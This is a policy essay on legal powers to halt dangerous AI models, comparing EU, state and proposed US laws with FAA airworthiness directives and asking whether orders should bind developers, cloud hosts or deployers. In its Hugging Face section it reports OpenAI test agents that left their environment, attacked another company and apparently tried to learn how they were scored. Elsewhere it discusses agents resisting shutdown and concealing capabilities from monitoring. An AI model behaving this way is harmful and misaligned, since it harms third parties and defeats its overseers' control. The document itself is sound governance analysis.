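Under Article 93 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, so it is usually the developer. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. The Commission can also hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead of making a request.

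Article 93 does not cover cloud hosts or deployers. If the Commission asked Anthropic to withdraw a model, Anthropic would presumably have to ask Amazon to revoke access on Bedrock, as it did in June. The developer of an open-weight model could stop distributing the weights but could not delete copies that other people already had.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are products built on models, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Many of these rules apply to an "operator", which Article 3 defines as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. Unlike the FAA's definition, this one includes companies that only make or sell the product.

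Article 79 lets each country's market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale there, act against a system they find breaks the Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They can require "the relevant operator" to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not do enough, they can ban the system from the national market. The Act does not specify which operator they must choose, so for a faulty credit-scoring system they could presumably address the software company, the bank that uses the system, or both.

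Operators of high-risk systems will also have to act in some cases without being ordered to. High-risk systems include those used for hiring and credit scoring, and some safety components of products. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the deployers. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authority.

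Article 26 is the Act's closest match to section 39.7 of the FAA's rules, because it requires the party using the product to stop. But the deployer has to recognise the danger on its own, while an airline can read the FAA's finding in the directive. A warning from the provider under Article 20 would reduce this difference.

Neither article applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

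Articles 79 and 93 have applied since August 2, 2026, so the Commission can already act against a general-purpose model. National authorities have less to enforce under Article 79 until the high-risk duties begin, although the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring already apply.

The Act does not name cloud hosts as a separate group. A host that sells another company's AI system could count as a distributor. Once the high-risk duties apply, a distributor must withdraw or correct a system that breaks the rules, or make sure someone else does. A host that only rents out computers fits none of the six roles. An older EU regulation on market surveillance lets authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website when nothing else would remove a serious risk. It is uncertain whether authorities could use it to cut off a model in a data centre.

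### California and New York

SB 1047 would have required both AI developers and suppliers of computing power to be able to carry out a shutdown. A developer that spent more than $100 million on computing to train a very large model would have had to be able to shut down the training and every copy it controlled. If a customer bought enough computing power to train such a model, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to be able to shut down the machines that customer used to train or run models.

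The bill required these companies to be able to stop a model, but it did not let an official order them to do so; the attorney general would have had to ask a court. The developer's duty also covered only the copies it controlled, so a company that had published its weights did not have to shut down anyone else's copy. The duty on cluster operators could have helped stop those copies, but only if they ran on a large enough cluster.

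Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it chose models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. These objections concern which models the bill covered and would apply equally to a bill that bound only developers, so they are not arguments against giving cloud hosts a shutdown duty.

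A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes no shutdown duty on anyone. Developers of frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

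New York's RAISE Act will also require developers to report incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 with Illinois's SB 315 and international rules, and describes an emerging consensus on making developers publish and follow safety plans. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a cloud host or deployer only if it also trains a frontier model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

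Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would require "covered entities" to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a covered entity to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

A company is a covered entity if it:

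- operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a product that incorporates one;
- makes the system available to others, for example through a hosted service; and
- earned at least $500 million from it, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the kill switch requirement as a duty on developers, but the bill does not require a company to have trained the model. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models, which it runs on Bedrock, so it would apparently qualify if it earned enough from them. A software company that sells a product built on another company's model could qualify too. A bank that uses the same model only for its own staff would not, because it does not offer the model to others.

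Because the bill binds companies that operate a model, it is closer to part 39 than its sponsors' description suggests. It is much narrower in other ways. An order under the bill would not bind a company that earned $400 million from a dangerous model, whereas an airworthiness directive binds even the owner of one small aeroplane.

Another weakness of the revenue test is that a new model has no revenue from the previous year. If "such technology" in the bill means a particular model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 at any time in 2026, because Anthropic released it that June. If it means all of a company's AI systems above the cost limit, revenue from earlier models would bring Anthropic within the bill. Homeland Security, which would have to update the definitions of covered entities and technology every year, could settle which meaning applies by rule.

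Homeland Security could issue an order only after a covered incident. These include:

- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- the model concealing what it can do, or what it is doing, from monitoring; and
- a loss of control, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

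Only the first of these requires harm, but officials still could not act on a test result that merely showed a model to be dangerous. The June order would have been hard to issue under this bill because Fable 5 had not escaped anyone's control.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users and other operators as far as practicable, and confirm to Homeland Security that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, which would not suspend the order, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Homeland Security would then check compliance by an audit or inspection.

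Under the bill, those other operators would have to stop only if they were covered entities and received an order themselves, or if the company that received one cut off their access. A deployer with its own copy of the weights could lawfully keep using the model after reading the notice.

Supporters say the bill fills a gap. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, said no current law guarantees companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill a "commonsense safeguard".

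A sudden shutdown could harm businesses that depend on the model, a risk that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) calls a continuity concern. The bill partly addresses this by requiring Homeland Security, when it writes the rules, to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its work to an earlier version, and the risk to critical infrastructure. But the department would not have to act on either, and the bill does not give deployers a right to a backup or advance notice.

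### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Roll Call describes the attacker as a combination of OpenAI's GPT and one of its unreleased models. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation" to measure their hacking abilities. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

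Lieu and Moran seem to have written the bill with other dangers in mind, which may explain why it fits the breach poorly. The published text has a drafting stamp of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) nevertheless calls the attack "the breach behind the bill", and the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

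OpenAI runs large models and earns far more than $500 million from selling access to them. But it had not offered the unreleased model to anyone and had earned nothing from it, so that model alone would probably not make OpenAI a covered entity. The GPT model in the attack could make OpenAI a covered entity if it met the cost and revenue thresholds.

The definition of a covered incident is a bigger obstacle, because it includes only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this breach began during such a test. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the evaluation. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left that environment when they attacked another company's live systems. Homeland Security's reading seems more sensible, but the bill does not define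 "other structured testing", so a court might side with OpenAI.

Even if the breach fell outside the test, Homeland Security would need to identify a covered incident. There is no public sign of 10 deaths or $100 million of damage. The breach would most plausibly qualify as a loss of control, which depends on whether the agents had an unintended goal. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, which OpenAI presumably did not intend either.

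Congress could resolve the problem by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment. Homeland Security could not make that change alone, because the bill lets it redefine only "covered entity" and "covered technology", although Roll Call reports that the agency would decide which incidents count.

A better definition would not have stopped this attack, which lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI discovered only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August 2026. An order then could still have stopped further tests and preserved the evidence.

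### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, defined as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. To do so, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from help with certain weapons, from a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or from the model evading control.

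The Secretary could act before any harm occurred. An order could also cover a model that only the developer's own staff used, so being unreleased would not exempt the OpenAI model. It is much less certain that the Hugging Face breach created an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage.

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and any other person who knows of it and "acts in concert or participation with" them. The language resembles the federal court rule on who must obey an injunction. The order would presumably bind a cloud host that knew of it and kept selling access under its contract with the developer. It might also bind a deployer that knowingly helped keep the model available.

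A company that had already downloaded an open-weight model and ran it independently would probably not be bound, because it would not be acting with the developer. The bill extends orders to modified versions of a model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer cannot avoid an order by making small changes. However, these provisions do not clearly bind independent users.

A host might also not know that an order is in effect. Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which take effect when the developer receives them. A host might therefore first hear of a provisional order from the developer, as Amazon apparently did in June.

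In other respects the bill would make halt orders more like airworthiness directives. Each order would have to describe the source of the danger, the restrictions, the timeline for compliance and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. If the developer could correct the danger, the order would also have to describe how. Anthropic had to negotiate these points in June.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing at Commerce, where the Secretary must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) emphasises that developers can go to court, but they generally cannot challenge a provisional order there until a final one replaces it. The June halt lasted almost 19 days, so a similar halt could end before a judge considered it, unless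 the developer raised a constitutional claim.

Section 8 would be the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit may not rule out another letter like the one in June, because Commerce could argue that use by foreign military intelligence is a different ground for restricting a model.

The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* uses the June order to show the uncertainty that developers and officials face without a clear statute. The paper discusses the earlier draft that Obernolte and Trahan developed into the FRONTIER Act.

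The main objection to that draft was that it would displace state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because of its effect on the states. The FRONTIER Act would displace less. It would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but states could still regulate how deployers use AI. Its sponsors say it is meant to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

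The federal rule on incident reports would often be stricter than California's, because it would shorten the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and cover losses of control that hurt nobody. But states could not adopt tougher rules later. Trahan now proposes to override only weaker state laws, though Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that she had not yet published new bill text.

### Anthropic's proposals

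On June 10, 2026, two days before Anthropic received Commerce's letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments block dangerous models, explicitly comparing this to stopping unsafe aircraft from flying. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) reports that, under Anthropic's plan, any new model above a set amount of training computation would need an independent investigation before release. The investigators would look at hacking, biological weapons, automated research in dangerous fields and loss of human control.

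This resembles a type certificate more than an airworthiness directive, because the government would examine the design before anyone used it. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the government could also reverse a deployment that failed the tests, which is closer to what a directive does. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had proposed mandatory government evaluations without a power to block release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

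Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, suspected that Anthropic wanted to "freeze the market" and keep its lead. His concern is reasonable when applied to costly tests before release, which an established company can afford more easily than a newcomer. It is weaker as an objection to a power to stop a model already in use, since Anthropic would be subject to that power too.

In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A halt would require a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold.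 The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Requiring a judge's order would protect developers from an order like the one in June. But it could delay action in an emergency, and judges are not experts on AI. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce act first, which is faster but gives developers less protection. Neither the published accounts of Anthropic's draft nor the company's statements explain whether a judge's order would bind cloud hosts.

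Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises the bill's narrow conditions for halting a model and the fact that AI companies could pay their own evaluators. The headline could mislead, because the draft requires an imminent risk of that much harm, not actual deaths. The concern about payment is stronger, because an evaluator may want the company to hire it again, even though the draft bars payment that depends on an evaluation's result.

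Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so the draft is consistent with that position only if it is strong enough.

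### Prospects in Congress

Neither House bill has passed, and both will expire if Congress does not enact them before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Lieu wants a vote on his bill before then. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said that Congress could combine it with 11 related bills for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the*, 2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026, which also describes several competing bills).

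Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead with her new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. President Trump could still veto any of these bills, and he has called warnings that AI will take over the world a "hoax".

Some other proposals would give AI users more responsibility without creating a halt power. For example, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would let people sue both the developers and the operators of AI agents over hacking. A company that expected such a lawsuit might stop a dangerous agent without waiting for an order.

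### When the time to report begins

An aircraft manufacturer must report a fault to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that the fault occurred. Most of the AI rules allow more time, but in several of them the reporting period starts earlier.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would begin when a developer learned enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred, so it could not postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. The AI Kill Switch Act's 15 days would start when the company "becomes aware" of an incident, a less precise trigger. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described the RAISE Act's 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If regulators apply it that way, New York's rule will have the same weakness as the FAA's.

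Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident immediately after finding that the system probably caused it, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone may have died because of the incident, and two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This is better than the FAA's design because the provider has some time to investigate before reporting, but not indefinitely. Like the other high-risk duties, the rule will have little practical effect before December 2027.

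For general-purpose models, the Act requires only a report "without undue delay". A voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025 sets more exact deadlines, including five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

If OpenAI learned on July 20 of its role in the Hugging Face attack, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by July 23 and the AI Kill Switch Act by August 4, assuming that both covered the breach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, written by a non-lawyer, interprets "loss of control" in the FRONTIER Act as including any model that escapes its test environment. That seems right, because the bill makes an exception for tests only when a model deceives its developer. California's SB 53 probably would not have required a report, since the attack does not seem to have injured anyone.

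Airlines and repair stations also report faults to the FAA. Among the AI laws and bills, only the EU Act clearly requires reports from ordinary deployers, and only for high-risk systems. The FRONTIER Act would allow, but not require, members of the public to report incidents. In the July case, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. A rule that relied only on the developer would therefore have delayed the first report.

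## Should a halt order bind the developer, the cloud host or the deployer?

A halt order should bind whoever runs a copy of the model, whether that is the developer, a cloud host or a customer. Section 39.7 of the FAA's rules likewise applies to anyone who operates an aircraft, whoever built or owns it. For AI, the equivalent of the operator is whoever decides whether a particular copy of a model runs. A copy here means a set of weights loaded onto computers and able to answer requests.

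Whoever runs a copy of the model may not understand the danger, and officials may be unable to find them. A ban on running the model therefore needs other duties alongside it, and these should fall on different companies.

### Who decides whether a copy runs?

The answer depends on how the model reaches its users.

| Arrangement | Who can stop it | Who would know it is running | Who could restart it |
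|---|---|---|---|
| The developer serves its own model | Developer; also the host, if the developer rents its machines | Developer and its customers | Developer |
| A cloud host sells the model under its own name | Host, and sometimes perhaps the developer | Host, developer and the host's customers | Host, normally with the developer's agreement |
| A customer runs the model on rented machines | Customer; also the host, by closing the account | Customer; the host usually cannot tell which model it is | Customer, on another host's machines if necessary |
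| Somebody runs open weights on private hardware | Owner of the hardware | Possibly nobody else | The owner, or anyone else with a copy |
| The developer uses the model only inside the company | Developer; also the host, if the developer rents its machines | Developer's staff | Developer |

A developer that serves its own model can cut off every user at once or shut down only part of the service. In February 2024, for example, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people and left the rest running, a case cited in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The company that bills customers may not control the service. AWS, for instance, billed customers for a Claude platform that Anthropic operated.

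On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model on its own infrastructure, and it revoked access in June 2026 after Anthropic asked it to. Microsoft's Foundry is harder to classify because Microsoft and Anthropic share the work of running Claude there. The FAA's definition of an operator would probably cover both Microsoft and Anthropic, since authorising the flights was enough to make American Air Network an operator.

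A customer can also rent machines and load its own copy of the weights onto them, using an open-weight model or one licensed from the developer. The host can close the account, but the customer can take its copy elsewhere. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a customer refused by one host can split its computing among several others, or several countries. If the model is open-weight, the developer may never learn that the customer has a copy.

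When a model runs on private hardware, only the hardware's owner can shut it down, unless someone cuts the electricity. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run it afterwards.

When a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders may notice its effects without knowing the cause. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems before anyone had traced it to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face could defend its own servers but could not switch off the agents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern models in use, reports that the EU AI Act covers AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. But nobody has worked out in much detail what the Act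 requires of these systems while a model is running.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

A developer that serves its own model is both manufacturer and operator, as if Boeing kept every 737 it built and sold only tickets. A good reason to bind airlines is that Boeing cannot ground an aircraft it has sold, but this reason does not apply to a model its developer still runs.

The arrangement also removes a useful check. An airline has its own engineers and flight data, so it can challenge what Boeing tells it. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how institutions halt dangerous machines, the law professor Perez (2026) argues that banks and hospitals depend on AI developers more completely than airlines ever depended on manufacturers, because they cannot inspect a model.

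A single action can stop millions of uses of an AI model. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 in one evening, whereas the owners of the 957 engines in the Lycoming directive each had to arrange their own work, and some could wait until the next overhaul. A halt order can therefore be much easier to carry out than a directive, but a mistaken order can do more harm because it cuts off legitimate users, such as hospitals, at the same time as hackers.

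An aircraft can be in only one place, and an inspector can see that it is parked, but model weights are easy to copy. Ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model on different chips, and Barnett says that proving a developer has deleted them all is an unsolved problem. Officials who order a company to stop running a model therefore cannot safely assume that the company no longer has a copy.

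A parked aircraft is also normally harmless, but a stopped AI agent may leave work unfinished. An agent is a system that uses a model to act through tools, such as an email account or a payment service. Stopping it does not recall its emails or reverse its payments. Perez adds that a capable agent may work against the controls meant to stop it, which no aircraft does. Those controls should therefore be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

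### The developer

The developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else, because it ran the tests and can see how people use its own service. It may also be able to fix the fault, as Anthropic tried to do by training a new filter in June. The developer is also easy to find, and in June a single letter to Anthropic was apparently enough to get both models taken offline everywhere.

This worked because Anthropic had kept control of the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that customers of such models can use a capability without possessing the technology. As long as that is true, an order to the developer can stop nearly every use. Officials do not need to find thousands of deployers, and most deployers do not need to understand the order.

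The argument fails once the weights leave the developer's control. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a developer whose weights are released or leaked effectively cannot shut down the systems other people build with them. An order could still stop the developer from distributing more copies and from running its own.

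A developer also has a financial interest in keeping its model running. Reddie worries that AI companies are becoming gatekeepers for important technologies even though their commercial incentives may conflict with public goals. A halt order takes away the developer's choice about whether to stop. But officials may have to rely on the developer's own tests to decide whether to issue one, so they also need other sources of evidence.

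A developer can also be unaware of what its agents are doing, even though it knows how it built them. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

A law that binds the developer by a legal title, such as "provider", can miss the company that controls the system. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies it, becomes that system's provider. The original company loses that title, although it may still run the underlying model and keeps any separate duties for general-purpose models. Perez concludes that the duty to act can move to a company less able to stop the system. A rule that binds whoever runs the copy of the model avoids this problem.

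### The cloud host

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using the companies that supply computing power as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. They gave these companies four roles:

- protecting models from theft;
- keeping records of who uses how much computing power;
- verifying who the customers are and what they are doing; and
- enforcing rules by restricting access to the machines.

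Governments already use private companies this way. Airlines must check passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and banks must look for money laundering.

Cloud hosts control the machines, and there are few of them, each typically serving several AI companies. An order to a host could work even if the developer had refused to obey, gone bankrupt or lost control of its model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centres. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* suggests that developers set up a direct line to their host in advance, so that the host can physically shut down the machines as soon as the developer asks.

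The main objection to binding the cloud host is that it may not know what its customers are running. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible", but stopping a particular model as "currently not possible" without looking at the customer's code or data. A host can probably tell from technical data, such as how heavily a customer uses the chips, that somebody is running a large model for many users, but not whether it is the banned one.

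Inspecting customers' work would expose trade secrets and personal data. "Confidential computing" may eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the data behind it. However, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that monitoring the content of work by customers who rent hardware to run their own models might require further advances in this technology.

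But this objection applies mainly to rented machines. Heim and colleagues excluded ready-made model services, presumably including Bedrock, from their definition of a computing provider. The host of such a service offers each model by name and charges for its use, so it can withdraw one without reading any customer's data, as AWS did in June. A host's ignorance of what runs on customers' machines is a good reason not to make it search them, but it doesn't justify exempting the host from orders about models it sells.

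Closing a whole account can also shut down systems that the order doesn't cover. A hospital, for example, might keep its appointment system on the same account as a banned model and lose both. To shut down only the machines running the model, the host would need either the customer's help or enough information to identify them.

A government also cannot assume that every host will cooperate. Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15. That readiness holds only if the company serving the model cooperates and its users are not highly capable attackers. None of the methods was adequate against a state-level opponent that served the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

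Some hosts are also developers. If Google runs its own model in its own data centre, binding the host adds no independent company that could overrule the developer. The proposal by Heim and colleagues would at least stop a company from avoiding its duties by describing its computing as internal.

### The deployer

At first sight, the deployer is the AI equivalent of an airline, because it uses somebody else's product and knows which uses matter. A hospital knows whether a model is drafting newsletters or helping decide which patient a doctor sees first, while the developer may see only two streams of requests. Deployers may also notice harm first, because it happens to their patients or customers.

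The argument is even better for agents. An agent's own program often runs on different servers from the model, and Perez identifies six places where somebody could interrupt such a system:

| Where to intervene | Who typically controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Company providing the model | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or use another tool |
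| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud host | Somebody can start the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Company providing the model | The program and any actions already under way |
| The specialised chips | Chip maker or regulator | Work on chips that companies already have, since export controls cover buying them |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | Effects the agent has already had elsewhere |

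Suppose an agent is paying a company's suppliers when the developer stops the model. The agent cannot plan more payments, but its program may still send those the model has already ordered. The deployer can cancel those payments or disconnect the bank account, which the developer probably cannot do.

Binding deployers is difficult in practice because there are so many of them, and many do not know which model is inside a product they have bought. This is why Greenberg Traurig's lawyers told companies to look for indirect connections to Fable 5. An aircraft owner can check a serial number against the list in a directive, but the buyer of a scheduling program may have no similar identifier to check.

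An order to every deployer would often be unnecessary too. Once Anthropic had cut off Fable 5, GitLab could not have continued using it. A deployer that sends requests to someone else's model uses the model without controlling it. In this respect it is more like a passenger, whom Part 39 does not fine, than an airline.

A halt order should directly bind a deployer that runs its own copy of a model, such as a bank with an open-weight model on its own servers, because the deployer decides whether that copy runs. Deployers should also have to stop agents they control, even when another company supplies the model.

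### Open-weight models

Models with published weights are the hardest case for a halt order. A ban on running such a model would still affect law-abiding companies, and hosts could remove the model from their catalogues. Officials could also order the websites that distribute models to take it down. None of the 40 laws, standards and other AI governance documents that Perez surveyed addresses these websites. But removing the download would only slow the spread of new copies, and people who already had the weights could keep using or sharing them.

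Safeguards inside the model would not solve the problem either. Ansari finds that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can remove controls built into the model. Controls on the platform that runs the model can survive fine-tuning, but a model on private hardware does not use such a platform.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because containing them afterwards may be impossible. He may be right about models that could cause a catastrophe with a few chips, but the argument is less persuasive for dangers that depend on scale. One person can run a copy at home, but serving millions of people takes far more machines, most of which are in large data centres. An order could therefore greatly reduce the use of a harmful open-weight model even if it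 didn't stop every copy.

Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic or cyber weapons as possible last resorts against a rogue AI system that has spread to personal computers. They do not know whether such a shutdown is technically feasible. Cutting off electricity would also harm the hospitals and homes that officials were trying to protect.

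A less destructive proposal is to build chips that stop working unless somebody regularly renews their authorisation, so that officials would not have to find a machine to stop it. But chips already in use would not have this feature, and whoever controlled the renewals would have great power over other people's computers. There would also need to be a reliable way to decide which chips should lose their authorisation.

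### A layered rule

The best starting point is a general ban modelled on section 39.7. Nobody could run a model covered by a halt order, or provide access to it, except as the order allowed. This would bind the developer if it ran the model, a cloud host that sold it, a customer that ran it on rented machines, and a private owner of the weights. In June, such a rule would have bound Amazon, Google and Microsoft directly, so the halt would not have depended on their agreeing to Anthropic's request.

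The ban should also cover modified copies. In aviation, an owner who alters an aircraft must show that the alteration has removed the danger, and someone who fine-tunes a dangerous model should have to do the same. Deciding when a heavily modified copy has become a different model would be harder, and the order would need to define this as clearly as possible.

Researchers might need to run the model to find the fault, so the order could permit limited tests on isolated machines, much as the FAA permits some flights to a repair facility. Without such an exception, the order could delay the repair needed to return the model to service.

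The ban would bind only the parties that run the model or provide access to it, so the law should add three other duties.

The first is to report danger. Developers should report faults they discover, and deployers should report harm they see. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident before it tells the authorities. Perez would have the deployer tell both at once, so that officials need not wait for the company whose product may be at fault. The developer would still get the information it needs to make a repair.

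Companies should also have to cut off access when officials order them to. Developers would disable their own services, and hosts would withdraw models they sold. If a customer was running the banned model on rented machines, officials would have to name the account or the machines, and the host would then have to shut them off. The host would not have to search all its customers' private work.

This duty would require companies to have a way to stop a model in place before anything went wrong. Perez examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that in about 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle but did not happen, cases involving physical harm or agents usually lacked the technical means to stop the system, and cases involving harms such as fraud and fake images usually lacked the legal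 authority. An order alone would therefore not have been enough in many of the cases most like an aircraft accident.

These figures are only a rough guide. Two language models classified the incidents, and the author reviewed some of their work. The method automatically counted fake images and similar content as cases where legal authority was missing. The database also collects reported harms, so it probably leaves out many systems that somebody stopped before they hurt anyone.

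The third duty is for deployers that provide essential services to switch safely to another way of working. The developer cannot do this for them because it does not know every hospital's procedures.

#### Several companies, one shutdown

One objection to binding several companies is that each may wait for another to act. Aviation law deals with this by making their duties independent. Ace Pilot Training could not excuse its missed deadlines by blaming its repair station, and a host should not be able to excuse itself by saying that the developer had not contacted it. The law should still hold one party primarily responsible for each running copy, namely whoever decides whether it runs.

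Companies with separate duties may still act in the wrong order. If the developer stops the model first, an agent may be left halfway through a task. Perez recommends making a shutdown plan before the system goes into use, and having it bind every company whose help would be needed. AI companies, hosts and government agencies could then practise it together, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also suggests.

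Voluntary cooperation may be enough in some emergencies, as it seems to have been in June. It was less dependable against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses worked together to contain it, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A legal duty matters most when a company's help is necessary but against its interests.

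Giving more companies the power to stop models also creates more chances for fraud. Somebody could send a host a fake order to stop a competitor's or a hospital's model. Hosts would need a quick way to confirm that an order was genuine and that the official who sent it had the authority to issue it.

An emergency power over hosts also needs limits, since it could interrupt many unrelated businesses. Under Perez's proposal, each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons and state the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short time unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and the affected companies could obtain a prompt review. An order with these limits would resemble an airworthiness directive more closely than the June letter did, although most directives do not expire.

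### When a hospital depends on the model

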